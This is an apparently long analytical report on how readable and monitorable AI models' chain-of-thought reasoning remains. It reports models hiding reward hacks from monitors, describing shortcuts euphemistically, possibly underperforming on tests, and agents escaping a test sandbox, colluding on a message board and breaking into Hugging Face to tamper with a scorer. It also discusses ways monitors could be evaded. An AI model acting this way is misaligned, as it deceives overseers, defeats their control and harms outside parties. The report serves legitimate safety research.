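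In another example, OpenAI told the models to think about anything except the question, which was about the nickname of an American official. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer. It combined the two abilities here by doing the work internally and writing about something else. Nothing in the text helps a monitor, which makes this example look much more alarming. But the question only required Astra to remember a name, so the description of the desk probably didn't carry any hidden reasoning.

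### What Astra leaves out without instructions

OpenAI also ran the monitorability tests from the study by Guan and colleagues, in which nobody tells the model to hide anything. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning, as did a monitor that saw everything. A monitor that saw only actions and answers did better on Astra.

OpenAI attributes most of the decline in the first of these scores to shorter reasoning. Astra writes less at the same effort setting, more often writes nothing or almost nothing, and tends to leave out or weaken the evidence the monitor needs. At medium effort, it scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on almost every test. On several tests, the difference largely disappeared when OpenAI compared long chains of the same length.

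Comparing at equal length is a good way to find out why the score fell, but it makes the model look easier to monitor than it is in real use, where a monitor has only the text Astra writes, and Astra writes less. A developer can ask for more effort, which takes more compute, but can't be sure the extra text will mention what matters.

Two tests, one on destructive actions and one on health questions accompanied by a patient's opinion, showed a difference even at longer lengths. In these tests, a change that OpenAI made to the task shifted Astra's answers, but the written reasoning gave grounds that seemed unrelated to the change. This is ordinary unfaithful reasoning, which can be explained without assuming that Astra used a code or had bad intent. It is still a problem for a monitor meant to detect the change's influence.

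On a set of coding tasks with no honest solution, Astra's short chains of thought were harder to judge because of how it described its shortcuts. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write that it was bypassing a restriction, whereas Astra often described the same kind of workaround as a normal way to organise code. OpenAI does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment, but the descriptions may mislead a monitor whether or not they are deliberate. A euphemism is harder to act on than an omission because it makes the workaround look acceptable, so the monitor may not check further.

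Astra's greater openness explains part of the action-only monitor's better score. On two tests, Astra's final answers acknowledged their influences more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. On two others, OpenAI found that the difference came mainly from mistakes the monitor made about GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra had not become more open.

AISI could generally follow Astra's written reasoning, but found it more compressed than that of GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, with more phrases whose meaning was unclear. AISI expects that a reader who knew the context would understand some of these phrases, but not all. It also has preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less legible late in long tasks, when a monitor of agents would most need to read it.

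OpenAI gives outsiders summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text, and in AISI's longest simulated cybersecurity tasks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing.

Other developers' models show signs of the same trend. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind acknowledges that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions. In AISI's report, Taylor and colleagues write that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI predicted in May.

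Less informative reasoning also makes other safety evidence harder to interpret. OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue 54,218 past internal coding tasks, and judged from the chain of thought whether they misbehaved. It flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, objects that a drop in monitorability invalidates results that rely on reading the reasoning, though not those based on behaviour alone.

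The objection is right in principle. But if both models misbehaved equally often, the monitor would have to be only 47% as likely to notice a case from Astra (34/73) to produce this difference. That is a large loss of sensitivity for serious misbehaviour, which usually leaves traces in a model's actions too. Astra also did better in OpenAI tests based on actions alone. In one, after a second model blocked a command as unsafe, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. So Astra probably misbehaves less, but how much less is not as certain as the two counts suggest.

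### Whether the need for text bounds the risk

If Astra can reason for longer without text and can control the text it writes, the remaining protection is that it still has to write out its reasoning on hard tasks. That protection would also fail if Astra could encode its reasoning in text that appears to say something else.

OpenAI and AISI both found that recent models sometimes evade a monitor when told to, and do so more often than earlier models. Models have had much less success when told to encode reasoning that they need for a hard task. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can reason steganographically, and infers from this that the risk of evasion "may largely be bounded to lower reasoning tasks".

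Other work supports this inference. In *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot repeated and extended a study by Emmons and colleagues, using 11 models from six families. The questions included hints that pointed to an answer. Models often followed simple hints without saying so, but when using the hint required a calculation, they did this hardly more often than would be expected by chance. The theory of serial reasoning predicts the same pattern.

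Dhoot also found that the tasks that require text vary with the model and the kind of hint, and that models don't always conceal a hint even when they could use it silently. Gemini 3 Flash was the model most easily swayed by hints but was only average at concealing them, while GPT-5.5 concealed the most and was only moderately easy to sway. So a developer can't use a model's suggestibility to estimate how much it hides.

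OpenAI's evidence is narrower than its conclusion. It comes from mathematics problems that the models had to solve secretly while writing software, and OpenAI chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. The tests therefore cover tasks that clearly need a lot of text, but not those that need perhaps 100 or 200 tokens, where a model would have much less to hide.

The monitor also had an easier job than it would have in practice, because it had a known target: irrelevant mathematics, which stands out in a programming task. Reasoning about how to damage software uses much the same words as reasoning about how to repair it, so harmful reasoning could be harder to pick out for a monitor without a known target. The test is good evidence that Astra can't yet disguise one kind of long reasoning as another, but weaker evidence that a monitor would recognise every kind of harmful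 reasoning that Astra wrote down.

The larger problem is that the limit on what models can do with little reasoning is rising. In spring 2026, the limit was tasks that took a person about three minutes. By September, on the available estimates, it may have risen to half an hour. The risk is limited to tasks that need little reasoning in both cases, but the September model can do much more within that limit. Another tenfold increase would raise it to about five hours.

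A long project can also consist of many short decisions. A commenter on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* pointed out that four minutes of planning is enough for a person to think of a harmless-looking first step towards an escape, and that a model with a long task could repeat such planning any number of times.

How serious this is depends on whether each decision relies on the results of earlier ones. A model needs no notes if it can decide from information already available to it, such as the files on a server. If it has to build on earlier results, it must record them in its text or through its actions, such as in a file it creates, and a monitor has some chance of noticing either.

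Reliability also matters, because a time horizon describes tasks that a model gets right only half the time. A plan made of ten such decisions, with no chance to correct a mistake, would succeed about 0.1% of the time (0.5^10). If the decisions were easy enough for the model to get each one right 95% of the time, the plan would succeed about 60% of the time. So the tasks that a model can reliably do in sequence without writing are well below its 50% horizon, though they may still be considerable for a model with a horizon of half an hour. A harmful act that takes a single command doesn't require a sequence, so even a 50% chance of success is a concern.

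The bound therefore holds for long reasoning in which each step depends on the last. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI similarly considers monitoring most useful where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning. It sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### Hiding on request

The controllability scores come from models that were instructed to control their reasoning. AISI limits its December finding to models given explicit instructions and has no figures for how often models omit things in ordinary use. In March, OpenAI described the ideal experiment as finding models that pursue bad aims on their own and testing whether they can control their reasoning to avoid detection. Testers use models that follow instructions because nobody has a supply of models that fit that description.

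A model's score on CoT-Control may overstate or understate the danger that it will hide its reasoning. A high score may overstate it, because a model that drops a word when a user asks may have no inclination to hide anything from its developer. A low score may understate it, because the instructions cover only a few kinds of control, and a model that is poor at alternating capitals could still be good at leaving out its motives. OpenAI accepts that a different set of instructions might have produced higher or lower scores.

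One of OpenAI's experiments with Astra comes closer to testing whether the model is inclined to hide its reasoning. The researchers told Astra that a monitor was reading its chain of thought, but did not ask it to hide anything. Astra wrote substantially less reasoning, and sometimes none. However, they had already instructed it to misbehave, because it rarely did so unprompted. In another experiment, on deliberate underperformance, the same kind of notice did not have this effect. So Astra has some tendency to write less reasoning when told it is being monitored, at least in some settings, but the experiments can't show what it would do if it had a harmful aim of its own.

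Elicitation is another difficulty, because a test only measures how a model responds to the prompts the testers thought of. In March, OpenAI used software to search for prompts that would raise controllability. The prompts it found worked on the types of instruction used in the search but worked poorly on new types. This might mean that the ability was absent, or that better prompts or some training would have brought it out.

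Redwood Research wants companies to settle such questions with stress tests. Researchers would use strong prompting or additional training to see how much they could get a model to reason without its chain of thought reflecting it. Outside experts would see the full results, run their own experiments and report publicly. This would test encoding much more strictly than just asking a model to try, since a model that fails when asked might succeed after training. But success after training would show that a developer could teach the model to do this, not necessarily that it already could.

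The outside checks on Astra fell well short of this. OpenAI reports that AISI had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent. AISI found abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, but it did not test whether Astra evades monitors and made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability.

### When a model suspects a test

All of these tests are harder to interpret if the model knows about them. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model might exploit that knowledge by underperforming on purpose to seem less capable, or by presenting itself as safer and more cooperative than it is. O'Brien notes that frontier models can already reliably tell tests from real use.

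Models now very often suspect that they are being tested. 凤凰网科技 reported that in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high effort setting and in 51% at the maximum. GPT-5.5 did so in 28% at the high setting. Because of this awareness and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment.

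Tests built from real work make models less suspicious than other tests do, but still more suspicious than real work does. In OpenAI's simulation with past coding tasks, Astra wrote about being tested in 9.6% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. After OpenAI excluded every case in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol.

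That check removes only the suspicions that the models wrote down. Astra is better than its predecessor at leaving things out of its written reasoning, so some of the remaining cases may contain suspicions that it didn't write down. The number of such cases is unknown and can't be determined from the chain of thought. OpenAI warns that this sort of reasoning may not stay legible in the chain of thought as training continues.

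A model may mention testing without changing what it does. AISI does not yet know how much Astra's belief that a situation is simulated affects its actions, and has begun follow-up experiments. It notes that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before doing something they shouldn't have. A model that writes "this is only a test" may be explaining why its misbehaviour doesn't count, or it may be about to misbehave in a real environment.

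Deliberate gaming would mostly bias the measurements in this section toward making hidden reasoning look harder than it is. A model gaming them to seem easy to monitor would do badly on tests of no-CoT capability and controllability, and would write its reasoning openly on tests of monitorability. High scores on the first two tests are therefore more trustworthy than low ones, since a model can deliberately fail a mathematics problem it could solve without notes, but can't solve one that is beyond its ability. The main exception is contamination, which can raise a score without the model doing the reasoning.

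Astra's large gains are fairly solid evidence of ability, though their exact size is uncertain. The failure to find steganographic reasoning is weaker evidence of inability, because a model that could encode its reasoning but hid that ability would have produced the same result. There is no evidence that Astra did this, and its effort on the other tests counts somewhat against the idea, since a model hiding its abilities would have held back there too.

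OpenAI also tested directly whether a model could manipulate its monitorability score. It told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to be either more or less monitorable on the coding tasks that have no honest solution. The instructions barely changed how often a monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating. Astra became harder to catch when told to be less monitorable, but no easier when told to be more monitorable.

Astra couldn't improve its score on request, but a model doesn't need that ability for its score to be misleading. If it can write as usual in a test and less openly elsewhere, its score would be accurate for the test but too high for its later work.

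## Training experiments on what makes reasoning easier or harder to read

Training shapes how a model writes its reasoning, so a developer can make that reasoning easier or harder to read, sometimes by accident. Accidentally making it harder to read is a particular problem for AI control, because a developer who doesn't notice will keep trusting the monitor that reads it.

### Rewarding reasoning for looking good

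Suppose a coding model sometimes cheats by writing a program that recognises the tests instead of solving the problem. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. The model usually writes in its chain of thought that it is going to cheat, so the developer has a monitor read the chain of thought during training and take away points for any plan to cheat.

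Suppose a program that passes the tests earns 10 points, the penalty for openly cheating is also 10 points, and honest attempts pass 40% of the time. An attempt that cheats openly earns nothing, an honest one earns 4 points on average, and one that cheats without mentioning it earns 10. At first the model hardly ever cheats silently, so training mostly replaces open cheating with honest work. But silent cheating earns the most, and with enough training the model will try it often enough to learn it. The monitor's alarms become rarer throughout, so the developer can't tell from them when the model is no longer cheating less but only hiding it.

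In experiments at OpenAI, Baker and colleagues (2025, *CoT Monitoring*) found that a little training against a monitor made agents more capable and better behaved. With too much, the agents hid their intent and kept reward hacking at a significant rate. Because it is hard to tell when this has happened, the researchers suggested that developers may have to avoid putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought, even if that means giving up some improvements in behaviour. OpenAI has since committed to not applying such pressure directly to its frontier models' reasoning.

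Google reports a similar effect in the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During a small training run in which the reward process could see the model's reasoning, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reward process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before.

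If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the original 100 and about 80 of the later 126. A developer who counted only the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have seen hacking fall by 10% when it had risen by 26%. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks at the end.

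### Pressure that reaches the reasoning indirectly

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) describes two ways in which training on outputs alone can make reasoning less informative, even when the chain of thought is hidden from whatever assigns the reward. First, the same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to make its answers look safe may generalise and do the same in its reasoning. Second, each word depends on the words before it, so safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, and when that answer earns a reward, training reinforces the reasoning that led to it. The researchers tested a countermeasure for each mechanism and report a Pareto improvement, meaning a gain on one measure without a loss on another.

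A badly chosen reward may also be enough to make reasoning harder to read. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) studied three open-weight models on tasks where they could hack the reward, including a judging task and a coding task. At the end of ordinary training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, monitoring the models' reasoning, had an average g-mean² of 0.13, and the older GPT-4.1 mini had 0.04. A coin toss would score 0.25, so the monitors must have missed most of what they were looking for or raised many false alarms. The stronger monitor scored higher, so some of the evidence was still in the text.

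### Better prediction and less writing

In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of how four parts of a model's development affect no-CoT capability and CoT controllability. Better pretraining and some architectural changes raised no-CoT capability. Reinforcement learning and training on data written by other models could raise controllability. OpenAI concluded that as it builds more intelligent models, they will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

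The pretraining result is the hardest for a developer to avoid, because it comes from doing pretraining well. Developers measure pretraining by perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next token of a text it has not seen. If the text has N tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp[ −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N ]

A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time.

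The link to unwritten reasoning probably exists because a model can't write out intermediate steps during pretraining. If a document contains "17 × 24 =", a network can easily predict the next token only if it can do the multiplication internally. Pretraining therefore rewards a network for doing in one pass what a person might do on paper.

Small changes in perplexity can hide large gains of this kind, because most tokens need little reasoning. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token page requires a calculation, and a better model raises that token's probability from 1% to 90%. If nothing else changes, the page's perplexity falls by less than 0.5%, for example from 8 to about 7.96.

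draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence that models built on base models with lower perplexity can do more without writing. (A base model is the network as it stands after pretraining.) Architectural improvements can add to the effect. The evidence is mainly a correlation, and a base model that predicts better is often also larger or newer, so perplexity may partly stand in for other changes. That matters less for forecasting, provided the relationship holds. draganover wants every leading company to publish its base models' perplexities alongside their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done.

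OpenAI has also proposed slowing AI development by capping perplexity. If the link to no-CoT capability is causal, such a cap might also help preserve monitoring. But much progress happens after pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models whose base models had the same perplexity, scores on a general index of capability rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% (plausible range 35% to 75%) of the rate for the best open-weight models overall. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text, which answers a criticism of OpenAI's choice of code.

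Ivanov did not measure unwritten reasoning, so the result doesn't show how much a cap would limit it. Under a cap, developers would have to rely on longer reasoning and more training after pretraining. Longer reasoning generally helps a monitor, but more reinforcement learning may not. Companies might also find ways to inflate perplexity. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be as capable as any other.

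### Why two results on reinforcement learning differ

OpenAI's November finding that reinforcement learning can increase controllability seems to contradict its March 2026 paper. In that paper, OpenAI tracked a version of OLMo 3, an open-weight model with seven billion parameters, during reinforcement learning on mathematics. The model's controllability score fell by more than a factor of ten.

The two results are compatible if the effect depends on what the training rewards. Training on mathematics problems rewards only right answers, so a model gains nothing by following an instruction to write its reasoning in lower-case letters, and over a long run it may stop following such instructions. Leading models are also trained on tasks that reward following a user's detailed instructions. That skill could carry over to their reasoning, as the effects of training for safe-looking answers can.

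Longer chains could also explain some of the fall, because models often write more as they learn to solve hard problems. If a model kept slipping in 2% of its sentences while its chains grew from 20 to 135 sentences, its score would fall about tenfold, from 67% to 6.5%. An experiment that varied the kind of reward while comparing chains of equal length would help separate the two explanations.

The November finding is probably the better guide to frontier models. The March result came from one small model trained on one subject, and GPT-6 Astra's high controllability fits the November finding better. It would still be a mistake to assume that reinforcement learning always pushes in the same direction.

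### OpenAI's accidental grading

OpenAI decided not to base rewards on the chain of thought, but found that it had not always kept the two separate. It built a system to detect such errors and ran it on earlier training runs. AI graders that helped set the reward could read the reasoning during some of the reinforcement learning for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. GPT-5.5 was not affected. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, exposing reasoning in 8% of the training episodes for three of its models.

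OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with outside researchers, who responded in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI thought the harm was small, mainly because letting graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and because the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its monitorability score, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

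Redwood mostly agreed, judging that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about the affected models. It still worried that the graders might have suppressed something rare. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, these graders scored 1.5% of training attempts. Redwood imagined that the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of those scored attempts, and that the graders penalized it only there, which would be 15 in every million training attempts. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) The model could learn not to mention the goal while the rest of its reasoning, and so its monitorability score, stayed the same.

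Comparing the graders' scores might not reveal this. Redwood pointed out that two graders that can't see the reasoning may disagree about 3% of the time if their prompts differ slightly. A 1% effect from seeing the reasoning could go unnoticed among such differences. Redwood guesses that the whole run used ten trillion tokens, in which case 1% of 1.5% of it would be 1.5 billion tokens. Even that could be more training than most published experiments on how quickly reasoning becomes less readable have used.

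In OpenAI's experiments, various amounts of grading did not change the reasoning, and all but one experiment involved more affected samples than any released model had. Redwood found this convincing for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. It was less sure about rare admissions of bad aims, which might disappear at a different rate, and it wanted OpenAI to test for something closer to them. Redwood estimated about a 3% chance that the grading had suppressed such admissions.

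Even in Redwood's scenario, a monitor could still catch harmful actions. A model that had learned not to mention its general aims would probably still write down the steps of a harmful action, because it would need them to carry it out. Redwood thinks the main loss would be to alignment research rather than AI control, since developers might miss evidence that a model had bad aims. Monitoring gives less protection, however, as models become able to do more without writing down their reasoning.

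How much outsiders should accept the reassurance depends partly on how much they trust OpenAI, because some of its claims rest on evidence it did not share and the scale of its training is a commercial secret. Redwood considered the case reasonable for readers who give the company the benefit of the doubt, but not convincing for those who suspect it of selecting favorable evidence.

Redwood also warned against focusing too much on this one error. OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier models, so a new model could inherit bad reasoning habits even if no grader ever saw its reasoning. A reader of the review added that such training could cause problems even when the earlier reasoning was readable, because imitating tidy reasoning may teach a model that its reasoning should look tidy. Either effect could do more damage than the small amount of accidental grading, and a scan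 for graders with access to the reasoning wouldn't detect either one.

### Readability as a by-product

Some training makes reasoning easier to monitor even when that isn't the goal. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether an answer is correct, for example by running code or comparing a number with the known solution. Nothing grades the reasoning, but several researchers had noticed that monitorability often rose early in such training. OpenAI saw the same rise in the two large runs described earlier.

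Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested whether this improvement holds across model families and training subjects. They found that it was real but not universal, and that it depended strongly on the training data, especially its diversity. A developer therefore can't assume that training on a narrow set of mathematics or coding problems will make a model's reasoning more readable on other work.

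The benefit probably arises because intermediate results that help a model solve a hard problem can also help a reader. But the reward depends on whether the text is useful, not whether it is readable, so useful text could be less readable later in training or on easier tasks. Xiong and colleagues also count faithfulness as part of monitorability, so their results measure more than whether a monitor could spot harm.

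### Training for monitorability

A developer could instead train a model directly for readable reasoning. The simplest method is to reward the model whenever a monitor judges it correctly, but an earlier attempt by MacDermott and colleagues produced only limited and inconsistent gains. This method also requires the developer to know in advance what the monitor should look for.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a model when its reasoning makes its output easier to predict. The method uses no monitor and no labelled examples of bad behaviour. This measure of predictability comes from their earlier work on information theory, where they used it to stop reasoning from deteriorating while a model trained against a monitor. Here they use it in a separate stage after ordinary training.

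For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The method then checks how likely each output is after its own reasoning and after each of the other chains in the group:

reward = (1 / length of output) × ln (probability after its own reasoning / average probability across the group)

Suppose there are four reasoning chains, and a short output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, and the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.3 is about 0.98. If the output were equally likely after all four chains, the logarithm would be zero, because the reasoning would not help predict the output.

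Chains in the most informative quarter of each group all receive the same reward, so the model gains more by improving its least informative reasoning. The training also penalizes the model if its outputs after a given piece of reasoning differ too much from what the original model would have produced after the same reasoning. This discourages the model from raising its reward by inventing a private code in which, for example, an unusual adjective means that a certain answer is coming.

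The researchers tried the method on models after earlier training had damaged their reasoning. One was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that had been rewarded for writing less. Its monitorability on a set of difficult science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered 42% of the loss on a broader set of exam questions and 24% on competition mathematics. These are modest changes to a score that was still high, and simply rewarding longer reasoning worked about as well here.

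A coding model that had learned to hide its hacks from a monitor was a much harder case. The table shows how often the model hacked, the share of hacks caught by a monitor that read only its reasoning, the share of hack-free attempts the monitor wrongly flagged, and how often the model's program was correct.

| Training | Hacks | Hacks caught | False alarms | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
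| Starting model | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 11.2% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 26.5% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 48.6% |
| Method without the penalty | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 20.7% |

With the full method, undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all attempts to about 17%. Most of the drop came from less hacking rather than better detection, since the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining hacks. Longer reasoning explains little of the gain in detection, because the model trained to write longer reasoning wrote about as much as the one trained with the full method but stayed almost as hard to monitor as before.

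The version without the penalty left even fewer undetected hacks, about 5% of attempts, and would have the higher g-mean² (roughly 0.44 against 0.36). Anwar and colleagues prefer the full method because its monitor raised far fewer false alarms and the model wrote more than twice as many correct programs. That choice makes sense for a product, where harm is rare and false alarms are a serious problem. A developer worried mainly about one very harmful act might prefer the version without the penalty.

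In another experiment, GPT-OSS-120B had learned to deny product defects to customers and to make its reasons harder to read. Before the new training, it denied defects in 56% of relevant conversations, and a monitor caught 40% of those denials. Afterwards, it denied defects in 24% of relevant conversations, and the monitor caught 93% of the denials. Rewarding longer reasoning left the monitor's detection rate at 39%.

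The method also helped a smaller model with undamaged reasoning. Monitors read part of the model's reasoning about harmful requests and predicted whether its response would be safe. The stronger monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose from 64% to 75% on one benchmark and by about five percentage points on two others, even though the reasoning became shorter. Probes that read the network's activations improved too. The evidence that the reasoning had more influence on the model's answers is weaker, because the changes were small compared with the measurement uncertainty.

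The monitors did almost as well when the researchers removed statements of the final answer from the model's reasoning, which suggests that the training did more than teach the model to state its answer there. In the coding experiment, the starting model often described a general solution and then wrote a program that only recognised the tests. After training, its description more often matched the program.

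*Learning to Be Monitored* tries a more direct approach on three models with up to 24 billion parameters. One method trains a model to imitate selected examples of reasoning, and another rewards it based on an AI judge's verdicts. The final evaluation replaces the judge with three other models as monitors. This is a good precaution against a model that has only learned to satisfy its judge, though one of the monitors comes from the same family as the judge and may share some of its preferences.

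### Whether trained openness would last

The method of Anwar and colleagues works best on reasoning that leaves out what the model is about to do. It would do much less about a code that already worked. The training reward depends on how well the model can predict its own output from the reasoning, so a model that can decode its own reasoning would earn a high reward from the start. The penalty might even preserve the code, because it discourages changes to what the original model's words mean. Anwar and colleagues accept that their method targets missing information and that legibility needs separate work. Developers would have to apply the method before a code appeared, or combine it with a test such as the steganographic gap.

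The customer-support experiment comes closest to testing a model with a reason to hide its reasoning. The model had earlier been trained on documents that described a monitor and threatened a shutdown if the monitor found signs of concealment, and the new training still reversed most of what the model had learned. But nothing suggests that the model tried to resist the new training. A more capable model that recognised this training could reason openly until it ended, then go back to hiding its reasoning. The reward also applies only to the prompts that developers include. If a model hides its reasoning only when it finds an unguarded password, and no training prompt contains one, the training does not directly discourage that behaviour.

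A model can also be in the habit of writing out its reasoning and still be able to hide it. According to Google, Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when told to. Training could strengthen the habit without removing that ability. On their science questions, Anwar and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in controllability after accounting for the length of the reasoning. They did not test whether their gains would survive further training or a model that adapts to evade its monitor.

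When a developer rewards a model for satisfying a particular monitor, a later good score from that monitor may show only that the model learned to satisfy it. Anwar and colleagues did not use their monitors in the reward, so their results are better evidence that the text became more informative. A stricter test would train one of two copies of a model for openness, then reward both for hiding the same behaviour. If the trained copy took much longer to start hiding it, its openness would be more than a surface habit.

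## Evidence from models in use

Some models on the market have already produced reasoning that people struggle to read. The best-known case is OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. Its raw chain of thought was mostly ordinary English, but it also contained words that made no sense in context, such as "disclaim", "marinade", "overshadow" and "illusions", sometimes repeated many times.

### The odd wording of o3

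The words may be a by-product of training. Reinforcement learning rewards a whole attempt, so if a stray word happens to appear in successful attempts, training makes that word more likely too. If the word does no harm, training doesn't remove it.

They may also be a private shorthand. For example, "disclaim" could have come to mark a line of reasoning that the model is about to drop. A reader would then miss information even though the model wasn't trying to hide it.

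The model may instead be deliberately encoding something so that a reader will miss it. This would matter most for AI control, but odd words attract attention, so a model could hide a plan better in ordinary text about a harmless subject.

In an informal test, one user added several of o3's odd words to an ordinary request for a new sudoku puzzle, and o3 did the task without commenting on them. When the user added random words instead, o3 noted in its reasoning that they were nonsense, and they obviously affected its output. This suggests that o3 treats its own odd words as nearly meaningless, which best fits the explanation that they are a by-product. But the words might still serve a function in the model's own reasoning, even if they have no effect in a user's request.

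Several of the same words appeared in the reasoning of GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, while GPT-5.1 wrote more normally. One reader who looked at reasoning from DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models did not find the habit there. This is some evidence that the habit is a quirk of one line of models rather than something reinforcement learning always produces.

Samples of o3's reasoning from before its safety training seem to contain much less of the repetition. If safety training caused most of it, the repetition is less likely to be shorthand, because a useful shorthand should develop while a model is learning to solve problems. This is less clear evidence against encoding, since a model might well learn to hide things while a developer is training it to look safe.

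A by-product can also become useful. The model o3 sometimes wrote about "watchers", apparently meaning whoever might be checking its work. A monitor that treated all the odd words as noise would miss this one.

Better evidence would come from experiments on the reasoning itself. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Test | By-product | Shorthand | Deliberate encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
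| Replace the odd words with unrelated ones | Results stay the same | Results get worse | Results get worse on whatever the model is hiding |
| Compare a word's uses across many tasks | No consistent role | A consistent role | A consistent role, or one that depends on a key |
| Tell the model that a monitor is reading | Little change | Little change | More encoding, or a switch to less conspicuous words |

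Replacing the words in a model's reasoning is a better test than deleting them, because deletion also shortens the text, and even meaningless filler can give a model more room to compute. If deleting the words hurts performance but replacing them doesn't, the model relied on the extra computation rather than on what the words meant.

If replacing the words does hurt performance, the steganographic gap can measure how much of their meaning an equally able reader would miss. But shorthand and deliberate encoding could both produce a gap. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know whether the words appear mostly where the model has a reason to hide something.

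Based on the public evidence, most of the wording is probably a by-product, and there is little sign of a deliberate code. The wording is still a warning for developers, because it appeared without anyone intending it and outsiders can't say for certain what it does.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

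The agents were trying to cheat on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack. On July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved.

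Written reasoning played no part in stopping the attack. OpenAI already monitored chains of thought, but it focused on employees' use of its models for coding rather than on research work such as this evaluation, so no monitor was reading the evidence that existed. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the break-in.

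That claim is plausible but needs some caution, because OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, when it knew what to look for. Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, independently investigated the agents' behaviour, but they did not check the claim because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the agreed scope of their work.

An alert also has to lead to action. On June 27, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using an internal service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop.

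It is also unclear whether a monitor would have needed the reasoning. OpenAI ran some of the transcripts through a system that reviews risky commands before an agent can carry them out. In these preliminary tests, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

The reasoning was much more useful afterwards, because it helped explain the agents' actions. METR and Redwood received about 1,300 transcripts with the full chain of thought, and used them to analyse why the agents joined the attack. The most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick or tamper with it. Other agents wanted solutions to particular problems, or credentials and infrastructure that the agents could share. These motives would have been much harder to establish from logs of the break-in alone.

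OpenAI used the same kind of evidence on a larger scale, reviewing reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past runs. It found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during training runs that contributed to the research model. Unauthorised communication between agents had not become much more frequent overall, but the more serious kind had risen sharply.

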